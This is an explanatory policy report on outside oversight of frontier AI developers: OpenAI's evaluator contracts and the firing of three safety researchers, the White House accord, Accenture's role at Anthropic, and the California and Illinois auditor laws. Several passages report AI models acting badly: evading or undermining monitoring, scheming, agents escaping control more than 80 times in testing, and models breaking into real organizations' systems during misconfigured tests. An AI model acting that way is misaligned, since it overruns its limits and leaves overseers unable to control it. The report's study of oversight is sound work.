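Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He believes the three researchers were fired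 for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term corporate interests, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

OpenAI denies this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It added that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It did not say what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

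Even if OpenAI is right, the dispute could make an evaluator's work harder, because employees who don't know why a colleague lost his job may tell evaluators as little as possible. Wang wrote that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention the employees who talk to them.

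### What each evaluator may do

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The main terms below come from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements, which thezvi quotes at length.

| Evaluator | Question | What it may see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine the controls on them, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and earlier versions of them, training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
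| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run have its own tests and monitors missed? | Samples of model versions, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | Are OpenAI's alignment tests good enough, and do they cover enough? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
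| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training? | The model's internal workings, through Goodfire's own software | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Both sides intend to do a second in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which would include studying how test results affect decisions to release a model. METR's work covers one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, will publish findings as its work goes on.

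UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons, for security or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The contract is stricter about Apollo's access to employees. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Follow-up questions about confidential information must go through OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

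Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

### How the contracts compare with the letter and the pledge

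The contracts come closest to meeting the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions in the number of viewpoints they include. OpenAI has brought in four organizations with different methods, while Anthropic has so far given employee-level access only to METR. But all four organizations are studying alignment and related safeguards, and the Forum wanted evaluators to cover a range of risks.

The evaluators differ in how independent they are of OpenAI. METR relies on donations, but Apollo has worked with OpenAI on research into preventing scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, so it will be judging a field in which it has collaborated with the company. Thezvi thinks Goodfire's task looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's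 favour, but a firm whose findings go mainly to the developer's own researchers is helping the developer more than checking it.

Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work is close to what the Forum asked for, and it improves on the summer's test of OpenAI's monitoring, when the evaluators could not disclose cuts. The restriction on Transluce is more serious. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests missed a danger in an internal model, the public may not learn of it, even though such models are one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company.

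The short terms may also weaken an evaluator's protection from retaliation. Transluce hopes for a second assessment and METR is still negotiating one, so OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by not going ahead with these assessments, without suing anyone or breaking a contract.

The contracts' biggest shortcoming is limited access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Outsiders limited to an approved list of people and documents mostly find what the company already knew to include, whereas an employee can ask any colleague a question and come across a problem by accident.

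What the evaluators assess matters as much as the access they get. Thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though he considers checking this an evaluator's primary function. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest.

### A retreat or a first step

Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to withdraw quietly. He argues that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Balesni recalls that in his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access, and he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the contracts to its promises under the White House accord and,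 as thezvi notes, did not mention the September pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The Forum's letter had been public for two months by then, so OpenAI had a draft standard to work from, though the industry had not agreed on a standard. OpenAI also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

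The better argument for patience is that OpenAI went further than any law required and chose capable partners. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, which outsiders testing a finished product never see. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step. Thezvi thinks the contracts break the pledge but is still glad OpenAI signed them and hopes they will lead to more. OpenAI's limits can also change. In the Hugging Face investigation, a two-day visit became six days after the evaluators showed what was missing.

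However, they got the extra days and data because OpenAI agreed, and the main exclusions stayed in place. It would be easier to believe this was a first step if OpenAI had named a date for the next one or said what access would follow. Only Transluce's follow-up has a rough date.

By early December none of the four seems to have published findings from these contracts. Transluce's first assessment could end around the new year, and Apollo's pilot will last until at least the middle of March. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users. It isn't clear whether this refers to a new restriction or to the limits Apollo described in November.

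### The six answers

| Question | Hugging Face investigation, July–August | Four contracts, from November |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | OpenAI, in agreement with METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave about $400,000 in credits | METR takes no fee; OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power |
| What may it see? | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied; nine researchers | Material for an agreed question; approved staff in some cases |
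| Who decides what is published? | The evaluators, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The evaluators, but OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Who can stop a model? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | METR, Redwood and their readers | The four organizations themselves and their readers |

Within OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the nonprofit parent's control of OpenAI, reports that the committee has formally requested two delays and met no resistance. The dates and reasons are not known. An evaluator's finding could prompt another delay, but the contracts do not let the evaluators order one.

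A court may be able to do more. On 16 November, the day OpenAI announced the contracts, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its conduct is a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

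Bonta's office could also demand information that an evaluator has to negotiate for, and it served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. Even so, the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his claim that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has already published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims.

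## The White House accord and the hiring of commercial auditors

OpenAI linked its four contracts to a promise it had made at the White House seven weeks earlier. That promise was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord creates work for commercial firms in a field where nonprofits such as METR have been the most prominent examiners.

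### What the companies signed

On 29 September 2026 President Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives and signed a one-page accord with six of them: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names several guests who did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, so the accord does not cover every large American developer.

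The signatories start from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the main clauses, which describe four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
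2. An internal team. This team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. A board committee. An independent committee of directors oversees the internal teams and the outsiders, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

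The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They wrote that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology evolves, but that they would take them regardless.

The first layer includes training, so a company can't satisfy it by watching only the products it has released. In the third layer, the outsider judges only whether the company's controls work as intended, not whether they are the right controls or how dangerous the model is. A company with undemanding controls could therefore receive a good report. METR's study of AI agents inside four companies was more open-ended, examining what those agents could do and whether anyone would stop them.

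The accord still marks a change in the administration's attitude. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best suited to this work because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose either a nonprofit with such ties or a commercial firm without them.

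Trump called the accord "morally binding". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports. President Biden had also relied on voluntary commitments from a similar group of companies in 2023. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that AI models have become much more powerful since then.

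### What the accord leaves open

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that it also does not specify what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai has an interest in this argument because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and stricter qualifications would probably favour it over competitors without accreditation. But her description of the gap is accurate. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* also finds that the document neither identifies the auditors nor sets detailed technical standards for what they must test.

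The companies are to develop the missing standards at their regular meetings. They know the technology best, but they would be writing the criteria for their own audits. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises businesses, warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

None of the four layers includes a report to the public. The auditor reports to the board committee, so a company could honour the whole accord without the public learning what the auditor found. An opinion article in Financial Express, by a corporate adviser who also invests in start-ups, compares such control over findings to a drug company deciding which trial results to publish. The writer accepts that some details are dangerous to publish, and suggests that an independent security reviewer could decide what to withhold.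 The public version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts and any serious disagreement with the company. This would improve even on METR's terms at Anthropic, where the company makes the cuts and METR can only object.

The accord also lacks penalties, a supervising agency and government certification. A company that breaks its promise risks mainly embarrassment. It might also face a claim that it misled the public, as OpenAI now does in California, but a court would struggle to decide whether a company had kept a promise as vague as "robust" controls.

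### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. Crowell & Moring also list Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

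On 3 December members of the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX attending for xAI. The White House then announced the first dates, which CNA (2026) reported:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for those controls are in place |
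| 31 January 2027 | An independent board committee meets to review compliance with the accord; the companies "will aim" to do this |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without agreed standards to audit against. If the company asks the auditor to help write the standards, the auditor will later be checking its own work. Desai gives a similar example of a firm that reviews controls it helped to design.

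The milestones also describe the auditor's job differently from the accord. The White House now expects the auditor to "monitor model safety", which suggests continuing work on the models, while the accord requires only an assessment of the company's controls. A company could read the task either way, so OpenAI can argue that its four narrow contracts already meet the December deadline.

So far the task force has brought the companies together and obtained dates from them. The accord gives it no power to inspect a company or reject an auditor, and the companies' own directors will conduct the first formal review of compliance. The task force's purpose may also weaken its oversight. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), Trump created it to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI, so its members might hesitate to criticize a company on which that lead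 depends.

### Accenture's place at Anthropic

The largest commercial arrangement predates the accord. On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Faculty, the British AI company that Accenture had finished acquiring in March. Faculty will assess alignment, test safeguards and attack models to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can observe models during training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They will also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, a task that none of OpenAI's four contracts covers.

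The September announcement described what Anthropic intended, and many details were still unsettled. In October METR was still the only evaluator with employee-level access, so Faculty had apparently not yet received the access described in the announcement.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year. Anthropic says the money will build capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as an investment in AI safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of it will pay for people who examine Anthropic's models.

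For now, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from the state or a pooled fund in the long term. The partnership is not exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as saying that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers.

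### What commercial firms can offer

Several kinds of firm, including Accenture, could meet the demand the accord creates. Vals AI, a for-profit company, measures how well models perform professional tasks in fields such as law and finance. Its results help customers choose a model, but a good score on legal work is no evidence that a developer would notice its agents breaking into someone else's computers. To satisfy the accord, a developer would also need a tester to examine its controls.

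Accredited assessment firms such as Schellman start with a company's controls, comparing them with written criteria and examining evidence that staff followed them. Some are adding technical tests. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, a common examination of how companies protect data, with a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, launched it with a company called AIUC. Quarterly retesting would suit a fast-moving technology better than an annual audit, but this service checks agents rather than the development of frontier models.

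The main argument for commercial firms is their size. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic. Accenture can recruit and train specialists and pay them commercial salaries, although few of its current employees could test a frontier model. If six developers need auditors by the end of December, nonprofits are unlikely to supply them all.

According to Desai, commercial auditors have also spent decades developing standards for competence, independence and quality control in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy. This experience is useful for much of what the accord requires, such as checking that a warning reached the right manager and that someone acted on it. Auditors can make these checks without understanding how a model reasons.

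Professional liability is another argument for commercial auditors. An auditor that does careless work may be sued or lose its accreditation, and a firm with large revenues can pay damages that a small nonprofit could not. The argument is weaker for frontier AI than for accounting, because it is hard to prove that an auditor's work was inadequate without an agreed standard. In addition, the client who could enforce the contract is the developer, which has little reason to complain about a report that is too lenient.

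### Other business and thin expertise

ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies formed a partnership in 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models into the work of Accenture's clients. A finding that Claude is unsafe could therefore damage a product that Accenture recommends. Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, the evaluating business, is also chief technology officer of Accenture, which profits from wider use of AI.

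The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, published the day Anthropic announced the deal, exclude evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. The deal also fits poorly with the independence Anthropic says it wants, since Anthropic would be paying an evaluator that is supposed to receive no funding from the developer.

Accenture's size offers some protection. Its revenue was about $70 billion in the 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic's entire billion went to Accenture, it would provide only about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose that, but it might be less willing to lose its wider partnership with Anthropic or the trust of other developers that might hire it. The record of auditors paid by their clients is a reason to take this concern seriously.

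Expertise is the other weak point. Faculty has tested models for leading AI companies, and its other work includes an early-warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most large audit firms have no comparable experience. Desai concedes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and evidence, and that neither skill alone qualifies someone to assess a whole AI system. An auditor without technical staff may have to rely on the developer's explanations in the areas where an independent view matters most.

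### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, AI models reached the systems of real companies during tests that developers ran with Irregular, a security firm they hire to probe their models. Such incidents raise the question of who is responsible for an evaluator's failures.

Several developers have disclosed models that exceeded the limits of a test. Anthropic said in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. "Misconfigured" means that the tests were set up wrongly, but it doesn't show who was responsible. A contractor may have designed the test badly, or the developer may have approved it without checking that the model was properly isolated. Both may also have failed to monitor the test as it ran.

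The accord assigns this responsibility to the developer. Each signatory promised to ensure that its models do not break into outside systems, with no exception for tests that a contractor runs. Anthropic similarly wrote, when it announced the Accenture deal, that independent evaluators "do not reduce our accountability". This is a sensible rule for the public, because a company should not be able to avoid blame by hiring a contractor.

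However, it leaves the contractor with little accountability. The developer can end the contract or claim damages, but a developer that shared in the mistake may prefer to settle quietly. The victims could sue, but they would first have to find out who did what. No accrediting body can suspend a firm from testing frontier models. The independent quality review that Desai proposes could help if the reviewers also examined how a firm isolates the models it tests. A firm involved in such an incident should also not judge how well the developer handled it.

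### The six answers

| Question | White House accord | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Each company | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | Not specified | Anthropic for now; it would prefer pooled or state money |
| What may it see? | Not specified | Access comparable to an employee's, according to the September announcement |
| Who decides what is published? | Not specified; reports go to a board committee | Not settled in September |
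| Who can stop a model? | Each company | Anthropic |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | The board committee that oversees it | Anthropic as the client; Accenture's management and shareholders |

The board committee comes closest to making a company act on an auditor's findings. It must ensure that the company fixes the problems it learns of, and it could decide that this requires delaying a release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has reportedly asked the company for such a delay twice. But the accord does not require a company to hold back a model until it has fixed the problem.

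## Private verifiers approved by the state: California and Illinois

The White House accord lets each company decide who counts as an auditor, but California wants that to be a public decision. Two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 require a state agency to approve private organizations that can assess AI risks and to keep a register of AI auditors. In July, Illinois instead required the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. In both states, the government sets the rules for these assessments and private organizations carry them out.

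### Regulatory markets

The idea owes much to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that self-regulation by companies is not enough. They would therefore create a market for regulation, which works in four steps:

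1. The government sets targets. It might fix the highest acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, for example, without telling manufacturers how to achieve it.
2. The government licenses private regulators that can show their methods will meet the targets. Each company must buy the services of one of them and follow its rules.
3. The private regulators compete for clients. Companies prefer methods that cost less or get in the way less, which gives regulators a reason to invent better ones.
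4. The government checks the results. A private regulator whose clients miss the targets can lose its licence.

Competition among private regulators is useful only if the government can tell a clever method from a lax one, because many companies would be happy with a regulator that asks very little. For cars, the government can do this by counting crashes. But the worst harms from frontier AI are rare or have never happened, so several years without a catastrophe would show little about a regulator's quality. A government could set substitute targets, such as how quickly a company detects AI agents that escape its control, but it would then depend on tests that experts still find hard to design.

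### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could seek certification from a private body authorized by the government. To encourage them to do so, the plan would protect a certified developer from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

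An early draft of California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange. According to the summaries of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. This protection was broader than in Ball's proposal because it was not limited to misuse by customers, but weaker because a plaintiff with good evidence could overcome the presumption and win.

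People harmed by a model could lose a great deal if certification gives its developer legal protection. The certifier judges the model before anything has gone wrong, and may know less than a court would learn afterwards, when both sides can demand documents. If the certifier was careless, the victim bears the loss. Legal protection also makes a certificate more valuable, so a developer has more reason to look for a lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

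In Ball's favour, lawsuits come only after harm has occurred, and a judge or jury without technical knowledge may set poor standards for everyone else. Developers may also be unwilling to volunteer for a strict examination if they get nothing in return. A legislature that offers nothing in return has to make audits compulsory or accept that many developers will not be audited.

### What California enacted

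California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate AI auditors as independent verification organizations, or IVOs (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). To qualify, an auditor must convince the agency of its expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing assessment methods. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use.

The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can manage its conflicts of interest. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The company may not manage the IVO or control its conclusions. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of failings such as misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

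The law explicitly doesn't require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit before developing or running an AI system in California, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the companion law, said that the state can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But under either law, developers can still choose to evaluate their own systems.

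An audit gives a developer only a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the other side can reply that it was too narrow. The clause doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a developer might get the same benefit from an auditor the state hasn't designated. This gives it less reason to hire an IVO.

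The public will learn more about the verifiers than about the models. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, its governance and any changes in funding that affect its independence, but the report need not include findings about any developer. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security matters if it explains why, and it must keep the unredacted report for five years.

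### A register of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering with the state. An audit is covered if it examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with California law. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic would probably fall outside this definition, because it measured the pace of research.

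Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the public register will show each auditor's name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, its accreditations, a short description of its services, and its operating procedure. The procedure must name any standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may then investigate and remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem.

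The auditor gives its report to the client. The report must describe the results, possible remedies for any deficiency, and material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. If the public could see the report, its description of those gaps would be a useful record of the developer's cooperation.

The rules on independence are stricter than those in most contracts between developers and evaluators. An auditor may not examine its own work, or accept a client if a financial or business tie could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The rule on ties might prevent Accenture from conducting a covered audit of Anthropic, given the wider partnership between the two companies. Someone who has left the client must wait 12 months before auditing work they were materially responsible for.

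The protection against job offers is weaker. An individual may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client within 12 months of finishing, but legislators removed that ban. Under the remaining rule, the METR researcher who was offered a job by Anthropic during a study could have accepted it the day after the study ended. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

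The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites an estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run under an earlier version of the bill. The final law allows the agency to charge auditors fees that cover its reasonable costs. A large accounting firm would find these fees easier to pay than a small nonprofit would.

### What changed between the drafts

SB 813 lost its strongest legal reward and then its power to set safety standards.

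| Version | Who approves verifiers | Who sets the standards | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early draft | The attorney general | Each certifier, within minimum requirements from the attorney general | The court presumes reasonable care if the model was certified |
| June 2026 draft | A state agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | The commission | No special weight for an audit |
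| Final law | The Government Operations Agency | Outside bodies, whose standards the agency and its working groups identify | An audit is relevant evidence |

The June draft was closer to a regulatory market than the final law was. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the commission would have written one kind of standard to show whether a system complied with state law and another to show whether it went well beyond it. IVOs would have specialized in the more demanding kind.

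The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven-member commission could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law replaces the commission with working groups, convened by the agency, that must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This brings in more knowledge, but it also lets the companies help identify the standards for their own audits. The agency no longer has to specify how safe a model should be, so California will approve private verifiers without setting the target that Hadfield and Clark put first.

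Business groups also questioned the whole idea. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the Chamber and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked rules for auditors' professional conduct. BSA, a software industry group, argued that policymakers should establish where independent verification is necessary before they create a system to govern verifiers. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that it is necessary for frontier developers, although SB 813 covers AI systems of every kind. The Chamber's criticism is a reason to have such laws, because the state can't sensibly rely on auditors until someone writes rules for them.

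Earlier attempts to require audits had failed. One version of SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, with the results going to the attorney general, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the law. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle had been the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and how, which the two new laws begin to provide.

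### The expert group's recommendations

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered the agency to speed up. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports new deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria, eight months earlier than the law requires, and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register. IVOs make their first annual report at least 12 months after designation, so these reports are unlikely to appear before the middle of 2028.

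In the order, Newsom also asked a group of four experts whether the state should go further. According to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026), the questions included whether frontier companies should have to place an IVO on site and have their safety filings verified. The members were Hadfield; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Rob Reich, a Stanford professor; and Jason Goldman, a former executive at Google and Twitter.

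On 18 November Newsom released their recommendations. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) lists first that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The standards would cover safety, security and transparency and would refer to national and international standards. This would restore the target missing from SB 813 and make verification mandatory rather than voluntary.

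The group also wants the state to license IVOs and to revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These changes would give California most of the regulatory market that Hadfield helped to design. But the group departs from her original model on one point. It suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them, which would largely end auditors' competition for clients.

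Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list of recommendations mentions the on-site requirement. Testing during training requires access to unreleased models, but a verifier could have that access without working on site. An off-site verifier would miss what METR's team at Anthropic can learn from colleagues and internal documents.

Some recommendations cover what happens after a verifier finds a danger. Developers would have to show that they can shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to act. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI. A verifier's warning would then reach an authority that can act on it, although the announcement doesn't specify how much evidence the state would need.

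The group proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. If the surcharge is a percentage of the fee, a company will pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a superficial one, which might discourage thorough audits.

None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, can sign or veto any that pass.

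### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois has already made the choice that California postponed. SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year (Illinois General Assembly, *SB0315*) and requires them to retain an independent auditor every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

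The auditor has a right to all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, a right that neither California law gives a verifier. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviations and assess the internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the audit team's conflicts of interest and the kind of information the team reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the report, and the developer publishes a high-level summary of it.

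These provisions address several of the problems in OpenAI's contracts. But much of the auditor's work will be checking whether a developer followed the safety framework that the law requires it to write. As under the White House accord, a company could pass by setting itself easy standards. It would at least have to publish the framework and justify any material change within 30 days.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may consider such audits useful, expect to pass them easily, or want rules that bind their competitors. Concerns raised by Anthropic and others led to amendments on auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

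Illinois requires audits but did not create a register or a licence for auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes California as the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. A developer could meet its audit duty in Illinois by hiring an organization that California has designated, but it doesn't have to.

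### Shopping for the easiest verifier

A developer in either state can compare the available auditors and hire the one it expects to be most lenient. Even honest auditors differ in how they interpret unclear evidence, and those who give developers the benefit of the doubt will tend to win more business. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, even though METR takes no fees from them.

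California's rule against payment that depends on the result removes only the most direct incentive for auditors to be lenient. A company can still pay the full fee for a harsh report and hire someone else the next year. The threat of losing a designation could discourage leniency, but the agency would have to notice it, which is difficult unless another auditor examines the same model. The agency might also hesitate to remove one of a handful of qualified organizations when developers need them.

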